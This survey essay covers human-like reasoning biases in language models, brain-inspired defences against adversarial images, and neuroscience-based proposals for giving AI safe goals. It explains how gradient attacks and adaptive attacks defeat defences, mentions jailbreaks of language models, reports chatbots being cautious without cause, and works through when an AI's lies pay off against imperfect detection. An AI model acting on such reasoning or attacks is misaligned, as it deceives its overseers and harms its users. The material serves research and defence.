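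In another 2025 critique, Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks where human performance is limited. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat back up to 256. It could also give reaction times of a millisecond, which is faster than any human can respond. Centaur had learned what people choose in the kinds of experiments it trained on, but not the limits that shape those choices.

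Even if Centaur predicted human answers perfectly, it would be an odd model for machine rationality, because it would give the wrong answer of 95% to the medical-test problem as often as physicians do. It could be very useful to a psychologist planning an experiment, but not to a patient who needs the correct probability.

In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues found another likeness in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models write more on problems that take people longer to solve. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* extends the comparison to finding the best explanation for a set of facts. However, almost any solver needs more steps for hard problems. A chess program and a grandmaster may both slow down in the same position while analyzing it in quite different ways.

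### Which human biases models share

Psychologists have also given language models the kinds of problems on which people make systematic errors. In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Yang Chen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases that affect business decisions. The models showed human-like biases in nearly half of the tests. They were overconfident, for example, but they largely took base rates into account and ignored past spending when deciding whether to continue a bad project. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at problems with a calculable answer but sometimes more biased on matters of preference.

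The largest of these studies, *The Bias Is in the Details* (2025), by Alexander Knipper and colleagues, collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models. Depending on the model and the test, 17.8% to 57.3% of answers fitted one of eight known biases, including anchoring and framing (choosing differently depending on how the options are described). Larger models were less biased in only about 40% of cases.

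When a model no longer shows a bias, it may just have memorized the answer. The Linda problem and Wason's card task appear in many textbooks and web pages, usually with an explanation of the mistake. A model that avoids the conjunction fallacy with Linda may still commit it with an unfamiliar character, so a good test has to use new problems.

Models also have biases that people don't. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave four language models moral dilemmas and compared their answers with those of people. Like people, the models preferred harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting, but more strongly. Unlike the people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model may say "no" both when someone asks whether to report a colleague and when she asks whether to keep quiet. Newer models than the ones in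 these studies may have different biases.

### Where the errors come from

A model might make human-like errors because it learned from text written by people who make them, much as a child picks up her parents' accent. Or something about its architecture might lead to the same errors independently, in which case the errors could tell us something about how brains reason.

Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky tried to trace the errors in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). Engineers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of instructions and good answers. The researchers took two pretrained models and swapped their fine-tuning data. Models with the same pretraining still had similar biases, whichever data they were fine-tuned on. If fine-tuning had caused the biases, each model should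 have taken on the other's pattern.

Fine-tuning still causes some errors. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of a model with and without it, and concluded that the tendency to answer "no" and the exaggerated bias toward inaction probably came from turning the model into a chatbot. Designers who try to make an assistant helpful and cautious may also make it cautious in situations that don't call for it.

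Training a model to predict text can also produce errors. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same for both. A model that has learned to produce probable text would make this mistake even if nobody who wrote the text had ever made it. The mistake might still look like a human bias, because people also find it easier to read what they expect.

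The experiment with swapped data can't separate the effects of training text and architecture, because the two pretrained models differed in both. Separating them would require training different architectures on the same text, and one architecture on different texts, then comparing the models' mistakes. If a transformer trained only on records of correct reasoning still neglected base rates, it would be very unlikely to have learned that mistake from its training text.

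## Brain-inspired defences against misleading inputs

Image-recognition networks make a kind of mistake that people rarely seem to make. An attacker can change a photograph of a panda so slightly that nobody notices, yet a network that recognised the original will label the altered image a gibbon. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. Since people still see a panda, one might expect a network built more like the human visual system to see one too. Mineault and colleagues had this kind of robustness in mind when they proposed copying some of the brain's traits and leaving out others.

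### How an attack works

An attacker can use backpropagation to change the image instead of the network's weights. She moves each brightness value, x, a short step of size α in whichever direction increases the error, E, and repeats this many times:

new x = x + α × sign(∂E/∂x)

Tiny changes add up because an image contains so many numbers. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. Suppose that raising any one value by a single level moves the network's score for "gibbon" up or down by 0.001, depending on the pixel. If every value changes by one level in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.4. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can make them all raise the score, by about 150 in total. A network can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail against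 an attacker.

The attacker's changes have to be limited, because otherwise she could replace the panda with a gibbon, and "gibbon" would be the right answer. Usually, no colour value may change by more than ε on a scale from 0 to 255, and ε is often 8. Some researchers instead limit the total change, √(Σδ²), where each δ is the change in one value on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white is a total change of √3, about 1.73.

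A network's robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that it still labels correctly after the attack. This figure can overstate the network's robustness but not understate it, since a better attack might find misleading images that the first one missed. Suppose a network favours "panda" over "gibbon" by 3 points, and an attacker could reduce that lead by 5 points within the limit, so a misleading image exists. If the designer rounds the network's output, a small change to a pixel usually doesn't change it. The calculated slope is then zero, as it is for a spiking unit, and an attack that relies on the slope fails even though the misleading image still exists. An attacker who knows about the rounding can remove it from her own copy of the network, find the image there, and use it against the original.

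Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and an attack designed for a particular defence an adaptive attack. A defence that has passed only a standard attack may just make its weaknesses hard for that attack to find.

### Whether people are immune

Adversarial images can sometimes mislead people too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The researchers had changed the pixel values in some pictures by up to 32 levels to make ten networks all choose the wrong label. They had also given several of the networks an extra layer that blurs an image roughly as the eye does.

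People made more mistakes with the altered pictures. The 38 participants produced 91 sets of results, because some judged more than one pair of labels. Accuracy was lower for altered pictures than for the originals in 69 sets, and lower than for control pictures, to which the researchers had added the same pattern of changes upside down, in 61. Poorer image quality alone therefore doesn't explain the mistakes. In another test, people saw an aeroplane altered so that a network would see a dog, and had to choose between two wrong labels, cat and dog. They chose dog more than half the time.

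These changes were four times the usual limit, and the pictures appeared only briefly. The altered pictures generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, looked for a weaker effect under easier conditions. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two slightly different versions of the same picture, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a named object. Some questions were odd, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

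People tended to choose the version researchers had altered to look more like a cat to a network. In one experiment, they did so 52% of the time when the changes were only 2 levels, while guessing would give 50%. A network that the researchers had not used to design the changes made the expected choice 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with larger changes, but they still made few mistakes when they only had to label a picture, even with changes of 16 levels.

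Other researchers disagree about how closely people's interpretations of adversarial images match those of networks. Zhou and Firestone (*Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 2019) found that people could often predict the label a machine would give to an image designed to fool it. Dujmović and colleagues (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*) attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour. When they controlled the choice of images and labels, agreement fell almost to chance.

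So the premise is roughly true, since small changes nudge people's judgements while completely altering a network's. But the comparison is unfair to the networks, because an attacker can calculate exactly how each pixel affects a network, and nobody can do that for a person's brain. The people in these experiments faced attacks designed for other systems, and they might do much worse against an attack designed for them.

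Veerabadran and colleagues also found evidence against crediting human robustness to the layout of the visual system. They altered some pictures using convolutional networks, whose design comes partly from the visual cortex, and others using self-attention networks, whose design does not. People clearly preferred the self-attention versions as examples of the attack's target object. The researchers concluded that people and networks share a sensitivity to subtle patterns in natural images, and that this doesn't depend on similar architecture.

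### Attacking cells in a monkey's brain

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, came closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway for recognising objects. They trained a network to predict each site's response, used it to design altered images, and showed these to the monkey. They then retrained the network on the new recordings and repeated the process over six days. For each site, they measured:

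sensitivity = average largest change in response / usual variation in response

The usual variation is how much the site's response differs from one ordinary image to another. Dividing by it makes spikes per second in a monkey comparable with the numbers inside a network.

The monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard image-recognition network. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in networks that had adversarial training, in which engineers repeatedly alter images to fool a network and teach it the right labels for them. The monkey's sites may be even more sensitive than measured, because Guo and colleagues could attack them only through an imperfect model of the monkey's brain.

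A site that normally responded weakly to dogs could respond to an altered picture of a dog as strongly as to the kind of picture that normally produced its strongest response. This took a total change of about 4 on average. People trying to spot a total change of 1 were right 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Guo and colleagues find it paradoxical that vision seems robust when the cells it depends on are not. They suggest that vision may be less robust than we think, or that the brain corrects the errors by combining many cells or at a later stage. The second explanation is plausible because they designed each attack for a single site, and an image that strongly affects one cell might barely affect thousands of others. If that explanation is right, a network that imitates individual cells won't gain this robustness, which comes from how the brain combines them. Single cells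 are also a poor model to imitate if ordinary adversarial training already produces units that are at least as robust.

### A model of the visual cortex in front of a network

Dapello, Marques and colleagues presented VOneNet, the best-known brain-inspired defence, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). They first compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 cells in the primary visual cortex of macaques. The networks that better predicted the cells' responses were also more accurate under very weak attacks, with a correlation of 0.85.

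This correlation doesn't show that making a network more like the cortex makes it robust. The three networks with adversarial training predicted the cells' responses better than any network trained without it, although their designers had not tried to imitate a brain. Robustness may therefore produce the likeness, or something else may produce both. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also found that only some measures of likeness to human vision predict robustness well.

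Dapello and colleagues tested the idea properly by building it in. They replaced the first layers of an ordinary network with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, which has three parts:

1. Filters that respond to stripes of a particular angle, width and position. The researchers chose these properties at random from the ranges that others had measured in real cells.
2. An equal number of simple and complex units, based on the cells that Hubel and Wiesel described.
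3. Random noise, which is larger when a unit is more active, as it is in the cortex.

The rest of the network learned from labelled photographs in the usual way. The researchers averaged its accuracy under attack and its accuracy on images with common faults such as blur. On this measure, VOneNet scored 18 percentage points higher than the same network without the front end, and about 3 points higher than the best rival defence. It lost little accuracy on normal photographs, whereas adversarial training substantially reduced accuracy on them.

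Adversarial training still did better than VOneNet against the attacks, and another method did best on the common faults. VOneNet had the highest average because it did fairly well on both, which makes it a reasonable choice for someone who expects both problems. The attacks were weak, though. The largest changed each value by at most one level out of 255, compared with the usual limit of 8.

The noise contributed much of the protection. Random outputs can mask the gradient, so Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradient calculations at every step of their attack. This was sensible, but attacks on a later noisy defence kept improving with up to about 100 calculations per step. Much of the benefit remained when they switched off the noise only during the attack, which suggests that training with noise had led the later layers to rely on sturdier features. The noise worked better in combination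 with the cortical filters, so it did not explain the whole result.

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that similar noise also protects networks that process sound, but makes them somewhat less accurate on normal inputs. Noise spreads a network's response to an image over a range, so its responses to the normal and altered versions overlap. Engineers can also arrive at this idea without copying the brain. In randomised smoothing, they train a network on noisy images and combine its predictions for many noisy copies of an image. This gives a mathematical guarantee against small alterations that holds with high probability.

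Later work has focused more on ordinary faults, such as fog in a camera's view, than on attackers. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) added a model of the processing that happens before signals reach the cortex, and removed the noise from its VOneNets for small images.

### Training networks to match recordings

Researchers can also use brain recordings to shape what a network learns. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed photographs to mice and recorded from thousands of cells in their visual cortex. They used a model of the cells to filter out the noise, and then calculated how similar the mouse's responses were to each of millions of pairs of images. During training, they penalised a network when its own similarities differed from the mouse's. In outline:

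total penalty = labelling error + λ × difference from the mouse's similarities

The network's penalty rose when its units responded quite differently to two photographs that the mouse's cells responded to in nearly the same way. The number λ set how much this penalty counted in training. The resulting networks resisted both noise and attacks better than ordinary ones, at least on small greyscale images.

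The experiment doesn't show that the robustness came from anything specific to mice. Any sensible rule about which images should look alike might make a network rely less on fragile details. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) used a rule based on the images' pixels instead of recordings, and this also improved robustness. This is the same kind of control as replacing HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer. The recordings may still add something, but robustness can improve without them.

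Experiments using recordings from monkeys and people have also been encouraging. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023) reported that training networks to match a monkey's inferior temporal cortex made them behave more like people and resist attacks better. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) reported a small but consistent improvement in resistance to attacks from training with electrical recordings from the human scalp.

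Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, point out that such gains shrink when a network moves on to kinds of images that were not part of the recordings. They still matched similarities but replaced the brain with a second "teacher" network, trained to cope with faults such as blur. When the teacher had learned 10 categories and the student had to handle 100, the student's accuracy on a mixture of normal and damaged images rose by an average of 4.5 points, about a third of the improvement from training it directly on damaged images. These results concern damaged images, not attacks, but they suggest that engineers can use this method from neuroscience without brain recordings.

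### Ensemble everything everywhere

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented a defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that seemed to do as well as adversarial training without its drawbacks. They argued that a person never recognises an object from one still image, because our eyes make tiny involuntary movements and an object looks sharper or more blurred depending on where it falls on the retina. They therefore gave their network four copies of each image at different resolutions, and randomly shifted the copies and altered their noise, contrast and colour.

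They also used the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still classifying it as a dog. A simple average of the layers' scores would be easy to manipulate. If two layers favour "dog" by 2 points and an attack makes a third favour "car" by 10, the average favours "car" by (10 − 2 − 2) / 3 = 2, while the median still favours "dog" by 2. Their method, CrossMax, adjusts the scores and then uses the median or another score that isn't the highest, so that one layer's extreme error can't determine the result.

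Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 categories, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has 100. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%, both higher than any previous result. When they altered images to fool the network, the changes often looked to people like the object the network was meant to see. Earlier researchers had noticed the same effect in networks that really were robust.

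In November 2024, other researchers made the first attempt to check these results and reported that an adaptive attack had reduced the defence's accuracy almost to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced this to a bug. The attack was supposed to change a value by at most 8 levels in total, but it could add another 8 in each of up to 20 rounds, for a total of up to 160. The researchers acknowledged the mistake, joined another group that had been testing the defence, and repeated the work within the proper limit.

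The corrected results still contradicted the original claim. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the publicly available version and attacked 100 images from each set. Each row from the fourth onwards adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
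| The standard test that Fort and Lakshminarayanan used | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| A simpler attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Design the changes on a copy that uses a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the calculation over the random alterations | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different measure of error | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The researchers reduced the figures to 10.9% and 13.6% by combining their best attacks. A program that labelled every CIFAR-10 image "cat" would score 10% under any attack.

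The standard test had failed because of gradient masking. The random alterations and CrossMax's choice of score made the network's output jump as the pixels changed, so the attack had no reliable direction in which to change them. Averaging over many random alterations smoothed out some of the jumps, and using a copy of the network without CrossMax smoothed out more. Misleading images designed on this copy then worked on the real defence. The researchers also modified the network so that every image had a misleading version nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time, which clearly indicated that it was too weak.

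In Fort's own preliminary test, a stronger version of the defence kept over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under attack. He also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures. He showed a lecture audience an altered image of a house that the network labelled a road, and one of a sea that it labelled a mountain, and most people chose the network's labels. But these were only two images, and the audience had to choose from a short list of labels, the kind of design Dujmović and colleagues criticised. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their altered images made sense to people and others didn't.

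The new tests could not check the claims of 78% and 51% because the versions with adversarial training were not public, so those claims remain unconfirmed. For the basic defence, an appealing explanation based on the eye and changes that looked meaningful to people were both misleading signs of robustness. Zhang and colleagues accept that arguments from human vision can help people think about a defence, but call them "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness". Among defences without a mathematical guarantee, they regard adversarial training as the only kind that has held up.

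### Language models

There is no good evidence yet that any of these designs protects a language model. Attackers can mislead such a model by adding a string of odd characters to a request, or by inventing a story that gets it to ignore its instructions. Text has no equivalent of a change of 8 brightness levels, because replacing even one word is visible and may reverse a sentence's meaning. The premise that humans are immune is also much weaker here, because people fall for misleading stories too.

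Vision matters more directly for models that accept pictures as well as text. So far, though, the idea of using several resolutions has helped attackers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used it to design images that mislead large models that accept both, including GPT-4. A better visual front end might block some of these images, but it wouldn't stop misleading text.

A brain-inspired defence for language models would also have to withstand adaptive attacks, which are fitted to the defence being tested. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried such attacks on 12 recent language-model defences. For most of them, the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

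### Seeing clearly and reasoning well

A reasoner that misreads its evidence will often form false beliefs, however carefully it applies Bayes' rule. Robust vision is therefore valuable to a machine that has to diagnose patients from scans or steer a car. But a machine that sees accurately can still reason badly from what it sees. The physicians who gave the wrong answer to the medical-test problem could read the figures but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

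Robustness to small changes is not the same as accuracy, since a program that always answers "cat" is perfectly robust. A good reasoner should change its answer when the evidence changes and keep it when only the presentation does. People do this well when they look at a slightly altered picture of a panda, but much less well when a psychologist replaces percentages with counts, so the brain is a better example of robust vision than of robust reasoning.

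## Brain-like motivation as a route to safe goals

A machine that sees accurately and reasons well can still do terrible things, because neither standard of rationality specifies its goals. People's goals vary, but most people care about at least some others. If researchers knew how the brain produces that concern, perhaps they could build it into a machine. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has developed this idea in the most detail. He thinks it might work, but he expects brain-like AI to be extremely dangerous unless someone first works out how to give it safe goals.

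### The learning and steering subsystems

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random connections and learns everything within one lifetime. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits that supply innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. In reinforcement learning terms, the steering subsystem computes the reward, and the learning subsystem finds out what leads to it.

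Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this account a remarkable synthesis, but not all neuroscientists would accept it. When a reader of Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) asked whether the brain really does reinforcement learning, Byrnes replied that this is "definitely controversial" and depends on the definition. The brain tends to repeat what has been rewarded, but it doesn't run the algorithms that AI researchers publish as reinforcement learning.

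The account has to explain how genes could make anyone care about a friend's disappointment. Genes can build a detector for sweetness on the tongue but not one for disappointment, because a child learns that concept from experience and the genome doesn't specify which cells in her cortex will represent it. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and his solution is a set of learned predictions that link the two subsystems.

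Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) explains the idea with a spider. The brainstem has a crude innate detector that triggers negative reward when a spider is in view. With only this detector, you could feel better by closing your eyes. But a predictor in the learning subsystem learns which thoughts tend to accompany the detector's signal. After that, merely believing that a large spider is somewhere in the room activates the predictor, and the steering subsystem responds with real negative reward.

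### How sympathy might arise

In simplified form, sympathy might develop in the same way:

1. A baby's brainstem responds innately to faces, voices and gentle touch, which usually mean that a person is present.
2. A predictor learns which patterns in the cortex go with that response. It comes to signal "I am thinking about a person".
3. Other predictors learn which patterns go with the child's own feelings, such as pain.
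4. Later, the child sees her friend fall over. Thinking about the friend activates the first predictor, and the idea of pain activates one of the others.
5. The steering subsystem responds to this combination with negative reward, so the child feels bad and learns to prevent or relieve her friend's pain.

The child also has to keep caring about her friend when they're apart. Suppose a predictor's output, p, starts at 1 and moves a tenth of the way toward the innate detector's signal each time she thinks of her friend. When the friend is absent, the signal is 0, so p falls to 0.9 after one thought and to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, after twenty. Her concern for absent friends would soon fade. Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids this by updating the predictor only when a person is present. At other times the learning rate is zero, so p stays at 1.

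Byrnes thinks similar circuits produce four social rewards, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and on what that person is thinking about.

| | In general | When the other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: it feels good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | Approval: it feels good when they think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: it feels good when they suffer | Provocation: it feels good to annoy them |

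This is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says it needs much more experimental evidence. The division into friends and enemies is also too neat. A reader of *Social drives 1*, his 2025 post on sympathy, objected that someone may feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier and still want the other side to lose. Perhaps the circuit could briefly reclassify the soldier as a friend, but the theory is hard to test if every counterexample can be explained this way.

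### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

An engineer could copy the learning subsystem without the social drives. She would then have a very capable learner, but would still have to choose its reward function. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that almost any reward function she is likely to choose will produce a machine that lies and steals whenever that benefits it.

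He reasons that a machine that can found a company or invent a new science can't be choosing its actions at random. It must either imitate people who do such things or search for actions that achieve its goals. Such a search will use any means available unless the goals rule them out.

Punishing bad behaviour doesn't obviously help. Suppose a lie earns the machine 1 point of reward, getting caught costs it 10, and the chance of getting caught is p. The expected reward for lying is:

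1 − 10p

So lying raises the machine's expected score whenever p is below 10%. The programmer may have meant to punish lying itself, but her program can deduct points only for lies it detects. A more capable machine can choose lies with a smaller p.

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on what a machine does and on the state of the world outside. Human social drives also respond to thoughts. Suppose a woman gains 1 point by lying, loses 10 if she is caught, which happens with probability p, and feels 2 points' worth of shame whether or not anyone finds out. Her expected reward is 1 − 2 − 10p, which is negative even when p is zero, so she would need no supervision. But if the lie would gain her 5 points, her expected reward is 3 − 10p, which is positive when p is below 30%. An innate reward for honesty therefore has to be strong enough to outweigh the largest temptation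 the machine will meet.

Byrnes doesn't expect current language models to be ruthless by default, because he thinks they get most of their ability from imitating human text. Readers pointed out that companies are using more and more reinforcement learning to train these models. They also asked whether a machine could learn to invent by imitating human inventors, who aren't ruthless. Byrnes answers that imitation can teach a model what people know, but not the open-ended process by which people learn new things over years. If he is wrong, imitation might be a safer route to advanced AI than copying the brain's learning algorithm.

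### Which drives to copy

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes proposes copying only some human drives, starting from sympathy and approval and leaving out schadenfreude and provocation. He thinks sympathy alone would be disastrous in a powerful machine, because the surest way to keep people feeling good might be to strap them to tables and give them heroin. Approval is supposed to prevent this. People who often imagine how they look to those they admire come to take pride in being honest or helpful, and someone who takes pride in honesty has a reason not to lie even when nobody is watching.

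He worries that such a machine's detectors for people might miss some humans, or might respond to teddy bears, so that the machine spent resources on the teddy bears' welfare. Continuing to train the detectors doesn't solve this, because a clever machine will eventually find situations that trigger them without being what the designers intended. If the designers stop the training, the machine's concepts will keep changing as it learns, and the detectors may no longer respond to what they were trained to detect. The frozen predictor that keeps a child loyal to an absent friend has this second problem.

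How the machine acquires its pride matters too. A boy may become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine and comes to admire others who do. Byrnes is wary of the first route for a machine because seeming honest earns approval just as being honest does, and is probably easier to learn. He prefers the second route, in which a machine that innately dislikes confusion might come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth, as he thinks he did himself. It would then advise people about the dangers of AI rather than act on its own. Byrnes writes of this plan, his favourite, that "I hate it and expect it to fail", but that the alternatives seem worse.

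### Humans as an existence proof

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope were more hopeful when they developed shard theory in 2022. They also start from a brain that learns by reinforcement and prediction, with fairly crude innate rewards. In their example, a baby who gets a reward from drinking juice becomes more likely to reach for juice when she sees it. Over time this habit becomes a "shard", an influence on her decisions that is active in certain situations and favours certain results. As an adult she has many shards, including some that favour her friends' welfare, and her values are roughly what they jointly favour. Reward shaped these values, but she cares about juice and friends rather than about maximising reward.

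Turner and Pope concluded that people are the best available evidence about how to give a learning system good goals. Billions of people have come to care about others, without any designer having written down what caring means. Byrnes likewise describes human social instincts as an apparent existence proof that reward functions can produce agents who aren't ruthless. The argument has four premises:

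1. People reliably come to care about others.
2. Innate rewards and ordinary learning are what make them do so.
3. Researchers can work out the process and reproduce it.
4. The process would have the same result in a machine.

A single kind person is enough to prove that a physical learning system can care about others, and the existence of cruel people doesn't refute this. But a designer who wants to reuse the process that made that person kind also needs to know how often it fails, and under what conditions.

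### How reliable human kindness is

Much cruelty comes from people whose social drives work normally. In 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland ordered his men to shoot the Jews of a village, and offered to excuse older men who didn't feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once, and he estimated that no more than 20% of those assigned to the shooting avoided it at any stage. Most were middle-aged men from Hamburg with no special record of violence. Many had families, so caring about one's own children evidently doesn't stop a person from killing other people's children.

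Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues write in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* that anger at another group can also make its members seem less human. A machine without schadenfreude or provocation might avoid some of this. But by Byrnes's own account, people also stop sympathising simply because sympathising is unpleasant.

In a 2007 experiment, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let people choose between $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. Other participants could see their own payoffs of $6 and $5 but had to click a button, at no cost, to see the stranger's. Many didn't click, and when the hidden payoffs were the same as before, fewer than 40% chose the equal split. A machine with a sympathy reward would have the same incentive to avoid finding out whom it was hurting.

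Psychopathy is a more direct test of the second premise. Psychopaths understand other people but feel little concern for them. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 1% of adults meet the usual clinical standard. Essi Viding and colleagues studied nearly 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins in 2005 and attributed to genes about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest. Twin studies can't identify what the genes do, but this one suggests that intelligence and an ordinary childhood aren't enough to make someone care. Something innate helps, as Byrnes believes, and a mind that otherwise works well can lack it.

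Psychopaths may be able to sympathise but less inclined to do so. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned convicted psychopaths while they watched films of hands caressing or hurting each other. Brain areas involved in sharing others' feelings responded less than in other men, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked the psychopaths to try to feel what the people in the films felt. If sympathy depends on habitually paying attention to others, an engineer would have to reproduce that habit as well as the reward.

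Innate rewards only partly explain why people behave well. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 conference paper, describes getting self-interested people to act for the good of others as the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies. Parents, neighbours, employers and courts all work on this problem. Some behaviour that seems to come from innate kindness may therefore depend on institutions that a machine would not grow up with or have reason to fear.

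The third premise is mostly a hope. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an article in The Transmitter by a co-author of the neuroscience roadmap, says that many of the most relevant human abilities are poorly understood, including balancing competing rewards and simulating other minds to cooperate.

### Power and unfamiliar circumstances

People acquire their values in a narrow range of circumstances. Everyone has been a helpless child, lives in a body that others can hurt, thinks at about the same speed as everyone else, and eventually dies. A machine might share none of these circumstances, so the fourth premise requires evidence about what happens to people when their circumstances change.

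Addictive drugs are one such change, since they produce rewards far stronger than any in the environment where the brain's reward system evolved. In a US survey that James Anthony and colleagues analysed in 1994, about 23% of people who had tried heroin had become dependent on it. But many people refuse to try such drugs because they don't want to become addicted, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Turner and Pope would see this as good news, because it shows that people can protect their values against their own reward system. Byrnes points out that it looks different to a programmer, because a machine that changes its own reward function to protect its current goals is just as hard to correct if those goals are bad.

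A more important change is that a superintelligence could have far more power than people do. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers both sides of whether people are honest only because there is always some chance of getting caught. His pessimistic side fears that a superintelligence could eliminate that chance, or win approval by brainwashing everyone into adoring it. His optimistic side replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they can brainwash, and that Lee Kuan Yew governed Singapore for about 30 years and stayed "pretty sane and humble". Byrnes concludes that some such motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set them up correctly.

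Experiments give some support to both sides. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let participants act as leaders who could pay themselves more at their followers' expense. Leaders with more followers and more options took more. Those who had scored high on honesty took less at first, but soon began taking more too. But Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found in 2012 that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their self-image, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. This finding fits Byrnes's emphasis on pride.

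All these people had far less power than a superintelligence would. The leaders in the experiment controlled small sums of money, and even Lee needed the cooperation of ministers, voters and neighbouring countries. The existence proof covers only people who depend on others, because nobody has ever observed a person who didn't.

### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from human history. For millions of years, natural selection "trained" people only to pass on their genes, yet people don't want to maximise the number of copies of their genes. They want food, sex, friends and music, which used to go along with reproduction, and they invented contraception once they had the technology. If engineers train a machine on one goal, it may similarly end up with other goals that match the intended one only until the machine becomes powerful.

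Pope replied in 2023 that this compares the wrong things. Natural selection shaped brains only indirectly, by selecting the genes that build their reward circuits and learning rules. Each brain then learned from its own rewards. Someone who comes to like ice cream because eating it is rewarding has learned normally. People also learn their values from the start in the world they are born into, rather than carrying over values learned in the Stone Age, so a hunter-gatherer and an office worker are the results of two separate training runs. Pope thinks training an AI system resembles one person's learning much more than it resembles evolution, because engineers can reward or correct particular behaviour as it appears, while evolution could change behaviour only by changing genes over generations.

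Pope is right that contraception doesn't show a brain rejecting what it learned from its own rewards. But the person who avoids heroin shows that goals can diverge from rewards within one lifetime. So even if Pope's comparison holds, engineers can't infer a machine's goals from its reward function.

His reply also depends on how engineers train the machine. It is strong when they check and correct the machine's behaviour throughout training, but weaker for the machine Byrnes has in mind, which would learn on its own for a long time from a reward function written in advance. Much like evolution, its designers would have chosen the rewards but could not choose the goals it developed from them.

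### The NeuroAI for AI Safety roadmap

Byrnes concentrates on rewards, but neuroscience might make AI safer in other ways. In their 2024 roadmap, Mineault and colleagues evaluated seven proposals and sorted most of them by three safety problems: robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (getting a system to do what people intend), and assurance (being able to check that it does). Proposals to simulate a brain are meant to help with all three.

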